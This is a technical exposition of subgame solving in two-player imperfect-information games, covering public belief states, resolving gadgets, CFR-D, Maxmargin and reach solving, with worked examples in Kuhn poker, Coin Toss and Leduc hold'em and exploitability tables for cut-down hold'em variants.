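A program can't solve the rest of the game from a public state alone, because the public state determines which deals are possible but not how likely they are. Those probabilities depend on how both players have played so far. A player's range gives the probability of each private holding at a public state, given that player's strategy. Kovařík and colleagues call a public state together with all the players' ranges a public belief state, as does *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020).

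To turn this into a proper game, Schmid adds a chance move at the start that deals out the possible histories. The probability of each history $h$ is

$$P(h)=\frac{P_c(h)\,r_1(h)\,r_2(h)}{\sum_g P_c(g)\,r_1(g)\,r_2(g)},$$

where $P_c(h)$ is the contribution of chance, $r_1(h)$ and $r_2(h)$ are the players' range probabilities for the cards they hold in $h$, and the sum runs over all histories in the public state. After that first move, play continues as in the original game.

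In the Kuhn poker equilibrium given earlier, the first player bets the Jack a third of the time, the Queen never and the King always. After a bet, the first player's range is therefore 1/4 Jack and 3/4 King. The second player hasn't acted, so their range gives each card the same probability. All six deals were equally likely, so the new chance move deals JQ and JK with probability 1/8 each, and KJ and KQ with probability 3/8 each. The second player holds the King with probability only 1/8, because the first player usually has it. The ranges alone don't show this, so the formula also includes the contribution of chance.

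Ranges are much more compact than a list of probabilities for every deal. In Texas hold'em, each player has 1,326 possible pairs of private cards, so two ranges take 2,652 numbers. Before any shared cards appear, a list of every way to deal both hands would take about 1.6 million. Two ranges are enough because players can't choose differently at histories they can't tell apart, so their strategies can produce only distributions that two ranges can describe.

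The new chance move replaces both players' earlier actions, so CFR would treat a player's own choices as chance events when it computes counterfactual values. Kovařík and colleagues avoid this by announcing the ranges to the players at the start, so that the algorithm can use the original probabilities. They admit that the approach seems "somewhat unprincipled".

Brown and colleagues use a thought experiment to explain why ranges are enough. Two players each receive one of 52 cards and can fold, call or raise. In a second version, only a referee sees the cards. On each turn, the player announces the probability of taking each action with each possible card, and the referee picks an action using the probabilities for the player's real card. The two versions are strategically identical if everyone knows both players' strategies. But in the second version neither player knows anything that the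 other doesn't, so it is a game of perfect information. A position consists of the public observations and 104 probabilities, 52 for each player. A move consists of 156 probabilities, one for each combination of card and action.

Ordinary search could therefore solve any two-player zero-sum game with hidden information in principle, but there are far too many possible positions and moves of this kind for that to be practical. In chess, the public state reveals everything, so each range puts probability 1 on a single possibility. *Student of Games* (Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues, 2021) can therefore use the same definition of a subgame for chess, Go, poker and the board game Scotland Yard.

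### One value for each holding

Like any two-player zero-sum game, a public subgame has a single overall value, but a player deciding whether to bet the Jack needs to know what betting is worth with that card. The solution is therefore summarized by a vector with one value for each private holding of each player.

After the first player bets in Kuhn poker, only the second player has a decision left. They fold the Jack and call with the King. With the Queen, calling and folding are equally good under the equilibrium ranges. The table shows the average value of the first player's bet, in chips, for three ways the second player can play the Queen. The last column weights these values by the first player's range.

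| Second player with the Queen | Bet with Jack | Bet with Queen | Bet with King | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | −1/2 | −1/2 | 1 | 5/8 |
| Calls a third of the time | −1 | −1/2 | 7/6 | 5/8 |
| Always calls | −2 | −1/2 | 3/2 | 5/8 |

All three rows are solutions of the subgame with the same overall value, but the values for the Jack and the King differ. The table also gives a value for betting the Queen, which the first player never does in equilibrium. A solver needs that value to confirm that checking is better.

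The values also depend on the ranges. If the first player bets the Jack 33% of the time, the second player should always fold the Queen, and a bet with the Jack is worth −1/2. At 34%, the second player should always call with it, and the same bet is worth −2. The overall value falls only from about 0.63 to 0.61. Schmid shows that, in general, the overall value changes gradually with the ranges, while the values of single holdings can jump at certain points. This matters for programs that learn to estimate these values. Schmid also proves that after a small change in the ranges, the old strategies remain nearly optimal and their values change only slightly.

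### What the first player could do instead

When we solve a public subgame, we still treat the opponent's earlier choices as fixed. Only the middle row of the table belongs to an equilibrium of the whole game, in which the first player loses 1/18 of a chip per hand on average. If the second player always folds the Queen, the first player can win 1/9 by betting every Jack and checking every King. If the second player always calls with the Queen, the first player can win 1/18 by not bluffing.

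For this reason, Kovařík and colleagues note that such a subgame should strictly be called a "value-solving" subgame, because solving it gives the value of that part of the game but not necessarily a strategy that is safe to play there. To choose a safe strategy, the second player would need to know that checking is worth −1 to the first player with the Jack and 7/6 with the King. Like the Sell values in Coin Toss, these values come from outside the subgame. If the second player calls with the Queen less than a third of the time, betting the Jack becomes better than checking it, and if they call more than a third of the time, betting the King becomes worth more than 7/6.

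## Resolving a subgame without becoming more exploitable

The first poker programs that split up the game ignored what the opponent could earn outside a subgame. They took both players' ranges from a precomputed strategy, treated them as fixed and solved the subgame as if it were a complete game. Resolving fixes this unsafe method by limiting what the opponent can earn against the new strategy to their values under the old one.

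### How unsafe solving can make a strategy worse

*Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* uses a deliberately poor blueprint for Coin Toss to demonstrate the problem. Player 1 chooses Play three-quarters of the time with Heads and half the time with Tails. After Play, player 2 guesses Heads half the time, guesses Tails a quarter of the time and forfeits the remaining quarter, giving player 1 a payoff of 1. Play is worth −1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 0 to player 1 with Heads, and 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2 with Tails. Player 1's best response is to sell with Heads and play with Tails, which earns 0.5 either way, whereas player 1 could average only 0 against an equilibrium strategy.

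An unsafe solver trying to improve player 2's strategy first works out how likely Heads is after Play:

$$P(\text{Heads}\mid\text{Play})=\frac{\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac34}{\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac34+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12}=0.6.$$

At these odds, guessing Heads wins player 2 an average of 0.2, guessing Tails loses 0.2 and forfeiting loses 1, so the solver always guesses Heads. Player 1 can still sell with Heads for 0.5 but now earns 1 by playing with Tails, an average of 0.75. The solver has removed the pointless forfeits but made player 2 more exploitable, because it relies on a 60% chance of Heads that is correct only while player 1 keeps following the blueprint.

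### Early endgame solvers

Poker programs used fixed ranges for years anyway. In *Approximating Game-Theoretic Optimal Strategies for Full-scale Poker*, Billings, Burch and colleagues describe two programs for limit hold'em that combined separately solved pieces. PsOpti1 ignored the first round of betting and solved the later rounds as if every hand were still equally likely. PsOpti2 took its ranges from a simplified model of the first three rounds and used them to solve the rest of the game after each of seven opening betting sequences. PsOpti2's method is not equivalent to solving the much larger tree, though Billings and colleagues thought that in theory it should be, apart from inaccuracies in the model. In rock-paper-scissors, solving with fixed ranges can fail even when the ranges are exactly right.

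Both programs did this work in advance. Gilpin and Sandholm (2007), in *Better Automated Abstraction Techniques for Imperfect Information Games*, did some of it during play, because there were too many late situations to prepare for individually. Their program took six days and 70 gigabytes of memory to solve a simplified version of the first three rounds of limit hold'em, but used only the strategies for the first two. When the fourth shared card appeared, it updated the probability of each hand using Bayes' rule and solved the last two rounds, usually in under a minute.

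Ganzfried and Sandholm, whose no-limit program solved the last round during play, knew that the method had no general guarantee but argued that its practical benefits justified it. A small endgame can be solved exactly by linear programming, whereas the iterative algorithms for large games only approach a solution. One no-limit program of the time was exploitable for 800 mbb per hand even within its own simplified game. Solving during play also lets a program group hands by how well they do against the hands the opponent probably holds. Groupings made in advance usually assume that the opponent could hold anything, which is unrealistic after the opponent has called several large bets.

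Their other main argument concerns bets that the blueprint doesn't include. Suppose the pot is 5,000, each player has 17,500 left and the opponent bets 10,000. A program whose blueprint includes only bets of 5,000 and 17,500 may treat this as 5,000. After calling, it plays as if the pot were 15,000 and each player had 12,500 left, when the real figures are 25,000 and 7,500. An endgame solver can start from the real figures.

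Ganzfried and Sandholm compared their program with and without endgame solving on hands where both versions reached the last round. Endgame solving gained 87 ± 50 mbb per hand against Hyperborean and 29 ± 25 against Slumbot (95% confidence intervals).

### The resolving gadget

Burch and colleagues keep the blueprint's trunk and summarize its play in a subgame by storing one value for each of the opponent's information sets at the start of the subgame. This is the counterfactual value that the opponent would get there with a best response to the blueprint. In the Coin Toss example, the stored values are 0 for Heads and 0.5 for Tails, written as ordinary averages. The new subgame strategy must not let the opponent get more than the stored value at any of these information sets.

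A few extra moves at the start of the subgame enforce the limits. The result is called a gadget game, and any method for solving games can solve it.

The gadget game begins with a chance move that picks one of the subgame's starting histories. The probability of history $r$ is

$$P(r)=\frac{\pi_{-\text{opp}}(r)}{k},\qquad k=\sum_{r'}\pi_{-\text{opp}}(r'),$$

where $\pi_{-\text{opp}}$ is the contribution of chance and the resolving player. The opponent's own contribution is left out. In Coin Toss, each side of the coin therefore comes up half the time, and it no longer matters how often the blueprint's player 1 chose Play.

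The opponent then chooses either to leave, which ends the game and means the opponent receives the stored value, or to enter the original subgame. The opponent makes this choice separately for each information set, so the solver has to prepare for an opponent who enters only when that is worth more than leaving. In Coin Toss, if player 2 always guesses Heads, player 1 leaves with Heads and enters with Tails, which is how player 1 would exploit that strategy in the real game.

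The last step is to rescale the payoffs. Dividing by $k$ makes the starting probabilities add up to 1, so every payoff inside the subgame has to be multiplied by $k$ to compensate. Leaving from information set $I$ pays

$$\frac{k\,v_{\text{opp}}(I)}{\sum_{h\in I}\pi_{-\text{opp}}(h)},$$

where $v_{\text{opp}}(I)$ is the stored value. Multiplying this payoff by the probability of starting in $I$ gives back exactly $v_{\text{opp}}(I)$.

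Kuhn poker gives an example where $k$ is not 1. Suppose the first player has checked, the second has bet, and we want to resolve the first player's response. Under the equilibrium given earlier, the first player checks the Jack two-thirds of the time, the Queen always and the King never. The two deals where the first player holds the Jack therefore have weight 1/6 × 2/3 = 1/9 each, and the two where the first player holds the Queen have weight 1/6 each, so $k$ = 2/9 + 2/6 = 5/9.

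| Second player's card | First player's possible cards, with gadget probabilities | Stored counterfactual value | Payoff for leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | Queen 3/10 | −1/6 | −5/9 |
| Queen | Jack 1/5 | 1/9 | 5/9 |
| King | Jack 1/5, Queen 3/10 | 7/18 | 7/9 |

Suppose the first player always folds the Jack and calls with the Queen with probability $c$. Entering with the Jack is worth $(1-3c)/6$ to the second player, so keeping this at or below −1/6 requires $c \ge 2/3$. Entering with the King is worth $1/9+(1+c)/6$, and keeping this at or below 7/18 requires $c \le 2/3$. The gadget therefore recovers the equilibrium call rate of two-thirds. An unsafe solver could return any call rate, because calling and folding the Queen are equally good against the second player's equilibrium range.

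A solution of the gadget game contains strategies for both players, but the program uses only the resolving player's strategy. To get a new strategy for the other player, it solves a second gadget game with the roles reversed.

### Why the whole strategy stays safe

Let $b_\sigma(I)$ be the opponent's counterfactual value at information set $I$ when they play a best response to strategy $\sigma$. Let $\sigma'$ be the same strategy with a new part for the subgame. The main theorem of Burch and colleagues states that if

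$$b_{\sigma'}(I)\le b_{\sigma}(I)$$

at every one of the opponent's information sets at the start of the subgame, then the opponent's best response to $\sigma'$ earns no more in the whole game than their best response to $\sigma$. In other words, the new strategy is no more exploitable than the old one.

The proof works backwards through the trunk. By assumption, the opponent's counterfactual values at the start of the subgame have not risen, and their values anywhere that can't lead to the subgame haven't changed. One decision earlier, each action leads only to information sets of these two kinds, so no action's value has risen, and neither has the value of the best action. Repeating this step back to the start of the game shows that the opponent's expected payoff, which is the counterfactual value there, has not risen.

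Solving the gadget game meets the theorem's condition. The opponent can leave at any starting information set, so they get at least the stored value at each one. The resolving player can play the blueprint, which limits the opponent's total to the sum of the stored values. In a solution, the total therefore equals that sum, so no information set can be worth more than its stored value.

During play, a program resolves only the subgame it reaches, but its opponent effectively faces a strategy in which every subgame has been resolved. The guarantee still holds, because changing the strategy in one subgame does not affect the values stored for a separate one.

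In practice, both the blueprint and the solution of the gadget game are usually approximate. Burch and colleagues prove that resolving then increases exploitability by at most

$$(n-1)\,\epsilon_S+\epsilon_R.$$

Here $n$ is the number of opponent information sets at the start of the subgame, and $\epsilon_R$ is the new strategy's exploitability in the gadget game. The bound assumes that the stored values come from two approximate equilibrium strategies playing each other, and $\epsilon_S$ is the most that those values can fall short of the opponent's best-response values.

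The factor $n-1$ appears because the solver controls only the opponent's total value. It might lower the opponent's value by $\epsilon_S$ at all but one of the information sets and raise it by the combined amount at the last one. An opponent who entered the subgame only from that set would gain the whole increase. Before the flop in hold'em, $n$ is 1,326, so small errors could add up to a large one in the worst case. If the stored values are exact best-response values, the first term disappears and only the solver's error remains.

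### The blueprint is a permitted answer

Resolving prevents a strategy from getting worse but does not require it to improve. In Coin Toss, suppose player 2 guesses Heads with probability $h$ and Tails with probability $t$, and forfeits otherwise. Playing is then worth $1-2h$ to player 1 with Heads and $1-2t$ with Tails. To keep these values from exceeding the stored values of 0 and 0.5, player 2 needs $h\ge 1/2$ and $t\ge 1/4$. Any strategy that satisfies both conditions solves the gadget game.

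| Player 2's strategy (Heads / Tails / forfeit) | Value of Play with Heads | Value of Play with Tails | Player 1's best-response average | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 (blueprint) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | yes |
| 3/4, 1/4, 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | yes |
| 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | yes |
| 1, 0, 0 (unsafe solving) | −1 | 1 | 0.75 | no |
| 1/4, 3/4, 0 (equilibrium) | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | no |

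*Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* points out that the blueprint is one of the solutions to the gadget game, even though it includes forfeits, which are never a good idea. Once player 1 is willing to leave with either coin, removing the forfeits gains player 2 nothing in the gadget game. The second row shows that removing them may not help in the real game either, because player 1 now does worse by playing with Heads but would have sold with Heads anyway.

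The gadget also rules out the equilibrium strategy, because that strategy would let player 1 earn 0.5 by playing with Heads, which is more than the stored value of 0. Allowing this would do no harm, since player 1 can already get 0.5 by selling. Later methods relax such limits by counting gifts, meaning value that the opponent gives up on the way into the subgame.

These weaknesses matter less for Burch and colleagues' original purpose of saving memory. If the blueprint is already close to equilibrium, a program can keep only the trunk and the values, and reconstruct an equally good subgame strategy when it needs one.

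### CFR-D

Deleting subgame strategies saves memory only after someone has computed them. Burch and colleagues therefore also developed CFR-D, a version of CFR that never stores a strategy for the whole game. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Use both players' current trunk strategies to calculate their ranges at the start of each public subgame.
2. Solve one subgame for those ranges and calculate both players' counterfactual values at its start.
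3. Add these values to a running average, delete the subgame strategy and move on to the next subgame.
4. When every subgame is done, use the values to update the regrets in the trunk, as in ordinary CFR.

The second step is unsafe solving, but this does no harm here because CFR-D does not play the strategies it finds. It uses them only to compute the values of actions in the trunk.

For example, in rock-paper-scissors, player 1 starts by mixing the three options equally, and the solver happens to return "always rock" for player 2. Rock, paper and scissors are then worth 0, 1 and −1 to player 1, so regret matching switches to paper. The solver now answers with scissors, and the values become 1, −1 and 0. Player 1 could exploit either reply, but the average value of each option approaches 0 over time, because the three values add up to zero in every iteration and regret matching stops any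 average from staying above zero. Resolving needs these stored values of 0 to make player 2 mix equally.

The subgame solution must choose the best action even at information sets that a player never reaches, because the trunk update also uses the values at those sets. CFR does this automatically. Other methods, such as linear programming, may need an extra calculation at the end.

After $T$ iterations, a player's average regret is at most

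$$\frac{\Delta\,|\mathcal I_{TR}|\sqrt{A}}{\sqrt T}+N_S\,\epsilon_S,$$

where $\Delta$ is the range of payoffs, $|\mathcal I_{TR}|$ the number of information sets in the trunk, $A$ the largest number of actions at any of them, $N_S$ the number of information sets at the starts of the subgames and $\epsilon_S$ the error in each subgame solution. More iterations shrink the first term but not the second, so the subgames also have to be solved accurately.

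Burch calculates the memory saved by splitting limit hold'em just before the fourth shared card. The trunk takes 5.6 gibibytes, and the values at the starts of the 142,155 subgames take 2.8 gibibytes. Solving each subgame takes another 6.9 gibibytes, which the next subgame can reuse. The total is just over 15 gibibytes, whereas storing the whole game would take 262 terabytes even if each number took half as much space.

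CFR-D takes much longer than ordinary CFR, which needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ iterations to get its error below $\epsilon$. CFR-D needs that many iterations in the trunk, and each one requires about as many again in every subgame, so the work grows as $1/\epsilon^4$. Halving the error therefore takes about 16 times as much work instead of four. Burch and colleagues considered the calculation for limit hold'em too slow to carry out, and researchers essentially solved that game in 2015 without decomposition. No-limit hold'em would also fit in memory if CFR-D split its subgames repeatedly, but Burch estimates that not even one iteration would finish within a human lifetime.

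### Tests in Leduc hold'em

Burch and colleagues tested both methods on Leduc hold'em, a small poker game with a six-card deck, two betting rounds and 936 information sets. Each player holds one private card, and one shared card is dealt face up between the rounds. The first betting round served as the trunk.

The first experiment took an almost exact equilibrium, stored the values at the start of each subgame and deleted the subgame strategies. After resolving, the strategy's exploitability kept falling in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of solver iterations. With an unsafe method based on earlier work by Ganzfried and Sandholm, exploitability levelled off at about 0.08 chips per hand, even though the method started from the same trunk.

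The safe method took only about a tenth of a percent longer. Ganzfried and Sandholm's objection that the work was too slow to be practical for no-limit hold'em applies much more to CFR-D than to the gadget.

The second experiment used CFR-D to solve Leduc from scratch, with 500 to 32,000 iterations in the trunk and 100 to 12,800 in each subgame. Exploitability fell as the subgame solutions improved, then levelled off because errors remained in the trunk and in the final resolving step. With more trunk iterations, it levelled off at a lower value.

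The third experiment tried to improve a flawed blueprint. Under its abstraction, a player holding the Jack could not tell whether the shared card was a Queen or a King, and a player holding the King could not tell a Jack from a Queen. This left the blueprint exploitable for 0.382 chips per hand. Resolving the second round without the abstraction reduced this to 0.33 within 200 iterations, and to between 0.23 and 0.29 after 2,000. The unsafe method settled at 0.39. Burch and colleagues say it ended so close to the starting figure by coincidence, and that unsafe solving could do better or much worse in other cases.

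Unsafe solving did slightly better against the original blueprint, winning 0.032 chips per hand compared with 0.028 for resolving. This is the ideal case for unsafe solving, because the opponent's ranges are the ones it assumes. Burch also tested both strategies against an opponent who plays a best response to the blueprint and so reaches the subgames with different ranges. Against this opponent, resolving did better by about 0.2 chips per hand, roughly 50 times unsafe solving's advantage against the blueprint.

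The exploitability of the resolved strategy kept moving between 0.23 and 0.29 however long the solver ran. Every strategy that keeps the opponent's values within the limits solves the gadget game equally well, so the solver does not favor the less exploitable ones. Maxmargin, a later method, rewards strategies that push these values further below the limits.

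## Using the slack: margins, gifts and estimated values

In Coin Toss, resolving permits a range of strategies, and player 1's average payoff can be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.5 depending on which one is chosen. Later methods either reward the solver for pushing the opponent's values below the stored limits or change the limits.

A short formula makes it easy to compare these methods on the Coin Toss blueprint, if we treat Sell as ending the game. As long as player 2 guesses Heads at least a quarter of the time, player 1 can do no better than sell with Heads and play with Tails. If player 2 guesses Tails with probability $t$, player 1 then averages

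$$\tfrac12(0.5)+\tfrac12(1-2t)=\tfrac34-t.$$

Within this range, player 2 improves only by guessing Tails more often. The blueprint does so a quarter of the time and concedes 0.5.

### Maxmargin

Moravcik, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *Refining Subgames in Large Imperfect Information Games*, proposed measuring how far a new strategy goes below each limit. The margin at one of the opponent's starting information sets is

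$$M(I)=b_\sigma(I)-b_{\sigma'}(I),$$

where $b_\sigma(I)$ is the opponent's best-response value against the old strategy and $b_{\sigma'}(I)$ the value against the new one. Resolving only requires that no margin is negative. Their method, Maxmargin, makes the smallest margin as large as possible.

In Coin Toss, if player 2 guesses Heads with probability $h$ and Tails with probability $t$, the margins are $2h-1$ for Heads and $2t-\tfrac12$ for Tails. Forfeiting raises neither margin, so $h+t=1$. The smaller margin is largest when the two are equal, which happens at $h=5/8$, where both are 1/4. Player 1 now sells with Heads, plays with Tails for an expected 0.25, and averages 0.375 overall.

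Moravcik and colleagues also proved that if the opponent's best response enters the subgame, exploitability falls at least in proportion to the smallest margin. In Coin Toss, player 1 enters with Tails, which comes up half the time, so the guaranteed drop is 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8, which equals the actual fall from 0.5 to 0.375.

In the thesis *Solving Endgames in Large Imperfect-Information Games such as Poker*, Ha (2016), one of maxmargin's inventors, writes resolving and maxmargin as linear programs. The resolving program has nothing to maximize, while the maxmargin program adds one variable, the smallest margin, and maximizes it.

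CFR can handle larger subgames than a general linear-programming solver, but it needs a game to work on. The Maxmargin gadget therefore differs from the resolving gadget in three ways:

- The opponent chooses a starting information set, and chance then picks a history within it.
- Every payoff after that choice is reduced by the stored value for that information set.
- The opponent cannot leave.

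In Coin Toss, player 1 picks Heads or Tails at the start. If player 2 then guesses correctly, player 1 loses 1 with Heads and 1.5 with Tails. If player 2 guesses wrong, player 1 gains 1 with Heads and 0.5 with Tails. Player 1 always picks the coin with the smaller margin, so player 2 does best by making the two margins equal.

Ha tested the method on Nyx, a program that came second in one of the no-limit events at the 2014 Annual Computer Poker Competition. The test re-solved about 2,000 subgames at the start of the last betting round, using the same bet sizes as Nyx but no card abstraction. The smallest margin averaged −518.5 mbb with unsafe solving, 8.8 with resolving and 101.5 with Maxmargin. Maxmargin was bound to come first because it maximizes the smallest margin. The negative average suggests that unsafe solving may have made Nyx much more exploitable, though the test did not measure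 exploitability.

A larger margin doesn't always mean a less exploitable strategy. In Coin Toss, guessing each side half the time gives a margin of 0 for Heads, so Maxmargin doesn't select that strategy, even though it concedes only 0.25. The strategy Maxmargin selects guesses Heads more often, which makes playing with Heads less attractive, but player 1 would sell with Heads anyway.

### Gifts from the opponent

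A player 1 who chooses Play with Heads against the blueprint gets 0 instead of the 0.5 available from selling. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* calls this loss a gift. When the opponent takes action $a$ at information set $I'$ on the way to the subgame, the gift is

$$g(I',a)=b_\sigma(I')-b_\sigma(I',a),$$

the value of the opponent's best action minus the value of the action taken. Reach subgame solving adds up the gifts on the way to each starting information set and raises the limit there by the total. The opponent can then earn more in the subgame with that holding, but not enough to make entering better than the alternative they passed up. This lets the resolving player concentrate on other holdings.

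In Coin Toss, the gift raises the limit for Heads from 0 to 0.5. The limit for Tails stays at 0.5 because playing was Player 1's best choice with Tails against the blueprint. Reach-Maxmargin applies Maxmargin to these new limits. The margins are equal when Player 2 guesses each side half the time, which lowers Player 1's average payoff to 0.25.

The equilibrium strategy, which guesses Heads 1/4 of the time and Tails 3/4, now also satisfies the limits. The paper swaps these two probabilities in one place. Reach-Maxmargin still doesn't choose this strategy, because the strategy's margin for Heads is 0.

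A gift can also turn out smaller than it looked. In the full version of Coin Toss, Sell leads to another subgame, and solving that subgame might reduce the value of selling with Heads from 0.5 to 0.25, which would remove half the supposed gift. In its experiments, the paper therefore counts only what the opponent could have gained through actions that end the game immediately, such as folding, because later solving can't change the value of those actions. Counting gifts in full still never makes the strategy more exploitable than the blueprint, as long as subgames that share a gift don't each use all of it. Counting only the gains from immediate endings also guarantees an improvement whenever the opponent's best response enters the subgame at an information set with a positive margin.

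### Sharing a gift between subgames

Another version of Coin Toss shows why subgames have to share a gift. After player 1 chooses Play, a public coin flip leads to one of two identical guessing subgames. In both, player 2's blueprint strategy is to guess each side half the time. Play is therefore worth 0 to player 1 with either Heads or Tails, while selling is still worth 0.5 with Heads and −0.5 with Tails. Player 1's best response is to sell with Heads and play with Tails, for an average of 0.25.

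If player 2 re-solves only one subgame, they can safely guess Tails every time there. With Heads, player 1 would earn 1 in that subgame but reach it only half the time, so Play would be worth 0.5 overall, the same as selling. With Tails, Play would be worth −0.5, also the same as selling. Player 1's average would fall to 0.

If player 2 applies the same reasoning separately in the other subgame, they always guess Tails in both. Play with Heads is then worth 1, and player 1's average goes back up to 0.25. If Tails had sold for 0 instead of −0.5, the average would have risen to 0.5, twice what player 1 can get against the blueprint.

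A program that re-solves whichever subgame it reaches must therefore ensure that the increases in the limits, each weighted by the probability of reaching that subgame, add up to no more than the original gift. In this example, player 2 can raise the limit for Heads to 0.5 in both subgames, then guess Tails three-quarters of the time in each and concede nothing.

### Estimating the values of good play

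Both Maxmargin and Reach solving start from what the opponent could earn against the blueprint. If the blueprint is poor, these values can be far from what the opponent would earn against good play. In Coin Toss, player 1 can earn 0.5 by playing with Tails against the blueprint, but only −0.5 against the equilibrium strategy.

*Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* proposes setting the limits to estimates of the values under good play. In Coin Toss, the true equilibrium values are 0.5 for Heads and −0.5 for Tails. With these as the limits, player 2 needs $h\ge 1/4$ and $t\ge 3/4$. Only the equilibrium strategy satisfies both conditions, so player 2 concedes nothing.

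| Method | Limit with Heads | Limit with Tails | Player 2's guesses (Heads / Tails) | Player 1's best-response average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmargin | 0 | 0.5 | 5/8, 3/8 | 0.375 |
| Reach-Maxmargin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1/2, 1/2 | 0.25 |
| True equilibrium values | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1/4, 3/4 | 0 |

A program usually can't know the true values, but even a crude abstraction may estimate them well. In a cut-down form of hold'em that ends after the flop, one player wins about 37 mbb per hand under perfect play. An abstraction 0.02% of the size of the game estimated this at 35 mbb. Its strategies were much worse than its estimate, with one player's losing 112 mbb per hand to a best response and the other's losing 21.

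The paper gives a bound for using estimates with Maxmargin. Let $\sigma^*$ be the least exploitable strategy that player 2 could reach by changing only the subgames. If no estimate differs from the true value under $\sigma^*$ by more than $\Delta$, the new strategy's exploitability is at most

$$\text{exp}(\sigma^*)+2\Delta.$$

The $2\Delta$ comes from two possible errors. If the estimates are too low, even $\sigma^*$ may exceed them by $\Delta$, so Maxmargin may have to let the opponent earn that much more than an estimate. If another estimate is $\Delta$ too high, the opponent can earn up to $2\Delta$ more there than under $\sigma^*$. The number of possible hands doesn't appear in the bound, because Maxmargin controls the worst individual value instead of the total. (The theorem assumes that the game has no private actions.)

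For example, suppose the estimate for Heads in Coin Toss is 0.4 instead of 0.5, so that $\Delta$ is 0.1. Maxmargin then guesses Tails 72.5% of the time and concedes 0.025, well below the bound of 0.2.

Using estimates gives up the guarantee that the result is no more exploitable than the blueprint. A program can restore the guarantee by adding the original limits as extra constraints, but it then loses some of the improvement. The proof applies to Maxmargin, but the paper found that resolving does far better with estimates in practice. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) also uses an estimate of the opponent's value as the payoff for leaving, instead of the best-response value its safety theorem requires, because the estimate is less conservative.

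### Allowing for errors in the estimates

Treating estimates as exact can lead to strange choices. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* gives an example in which the opponent's estimated values are 1 with one holding and 10 with another. One strategy would reduce them to 0.99 and 9.99. A second would raise the lower value to 1.01 but reduce the higher one to 0. Resolving and Maxmargin both choose the first strategy, because the second raises one value 0.01 above its estimate. If the estimates might be wrong, the second strategy is probably much better.

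Distributional alternative payoffs deal with this by making the payoff for leaving random. The opponent sees the actual amount before deciding whether to enter, but the resolving player doesn't. Suppose both payoffs in the example follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. The opponent's expected payoffs for the two holdings then total about 11.79 against the cautious strategy and 11.40 against the alternative, so the solver chooses the alternative.

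With very narrow distributions, the method gives the same result as resolving with fixed payoffs, while with very wide ones it maximizes the sum of the margins, even if some are negative. The opponent could respond differently to every possible payoff, which would make the gadget infinitely large. The solver avoids this by having the opponent enter with the probability that the random payoff is no higher than the current value of entering.

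### Exploitability in flop and turn hold'em

The same paper measured the exploitability of these methods in cut-down versions of no-limit hold'em. Flop hold'em ends after the betting on the first three shared cards, and turn hold'em after the betting on the fourth. Both allow only a few bet sizes. The blueprints distinguished every hand in the earlier betting rounds but grouped similar hands into buckets in the last one. In flop hold'em, each betting sequence has 1,286,792 information sets after the flop, which the blueprints grouped into 200, 2,000 or 30,000 buckets. The turn hold'em blueprints grouped about 55 million information sets into 200, 2,000 or 20,000 buckets.

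Each method then re-solved the last betting round without grouping any hands. The table gives the resulting exploitability in mbb per hand, measured in the game without card abstraction.

| Method | Small flop game, 200 buckets | Small flop game, 30,000 | Large flop game, 200 | Large flop game, 30,000 | Turn game, 200 | Turn game, 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 88.7 | 9.1 | 283.7 | 41.4 | 684.6 | 345.5 |
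| Unsafe solving | 14.7 | 0.6 | 65.6 | 396.8 | 130.4 | 79.3 |
| Resolving | 60.2 | 5.4 | 179.6 | 23.1 | 454.9 | 251.8 |
| Maxmargin | 30.1 | 4.3 | 134.7 | 19.5 | 427.6 | 234.4 |
| Reach-Maxmargin | 29.9 | 4.1 | 134.0 | 18.8 | 424.4 | 233.5 |
| Resolving with estimates | 11.7 | 2.4 | 52.6 | 30.1 | 120.6 | 76.4 |
| Estimates, distributions and undivided gifts | 9.6 | 1.7 | 49.1 | 8.8 | 113.3 | 70.7 |

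Unsafe solving beat both resolving and Maxmargin in eight of the nine settings, including the three with 2,000 buckets that the table leaves out. In the other, the large flop game with 30,000 buckets, it made the strategy almost ten times as exploitable as the blueprint. The same method had worked well in the same game with only 200 buckets, so a bad blueprint wasn't the cause. The paper cites the result as an example of how variable unsafe solving is, but doesn't explain what caused it.

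The safe methods never did worse than the blueprint, but this is a weak guarantee when the blueprint is poor, because the limits tie the new strategy to what the blueprint allowed. With 200 buckets in the large flop game, Maxmargin more than halved the blueprint's exploitability but was still about twice as exploitable as unsafe solving.

These results suggest that unsafe solving does better on average and that the safe methods protect better against a very bad result. The choice is harder in full no-limit hold'em because the game is too large to compute exact exploitability and check whether a particular result is bad. Using estimated values considerably narrows the gap between the safe methods and unsafe solving. The version in the last row beat resolving and Maxmargin in all nine settings, and unsafe solving in seven of them. However, it has no guarantee for a particular blueprint, and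 estimates alone did worse than Maxmargin in the large flop game with 30,000 buckets.

Reach solving helped in every test, but only slightly when it divided gifts safely. There are 1,755 strategically different flops, and many of the subgames that follow them don't use their share of a gift. Multiplying the gifts by 1,755 reduced exploitability further in these tests but weakened the guarantee. In a separate test on flop hold'em, a factor of about 1,000 worked best, while a factor of 100,000 did worse than Maxmargin without gifts.

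### Choosing between equilibria of the gadget

Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games*, return to the solver's freedom to choose between solutions. Gadget games typically have infinitely many equilibria. These all have the same value in the gadget, but some can be much more exploitable than others in the full game. If the opponent would leave with a particular hand, the gadget gives the resolving player no incentive to play well against that hand, even though the opponent may still reach the subgame with it in the real game.

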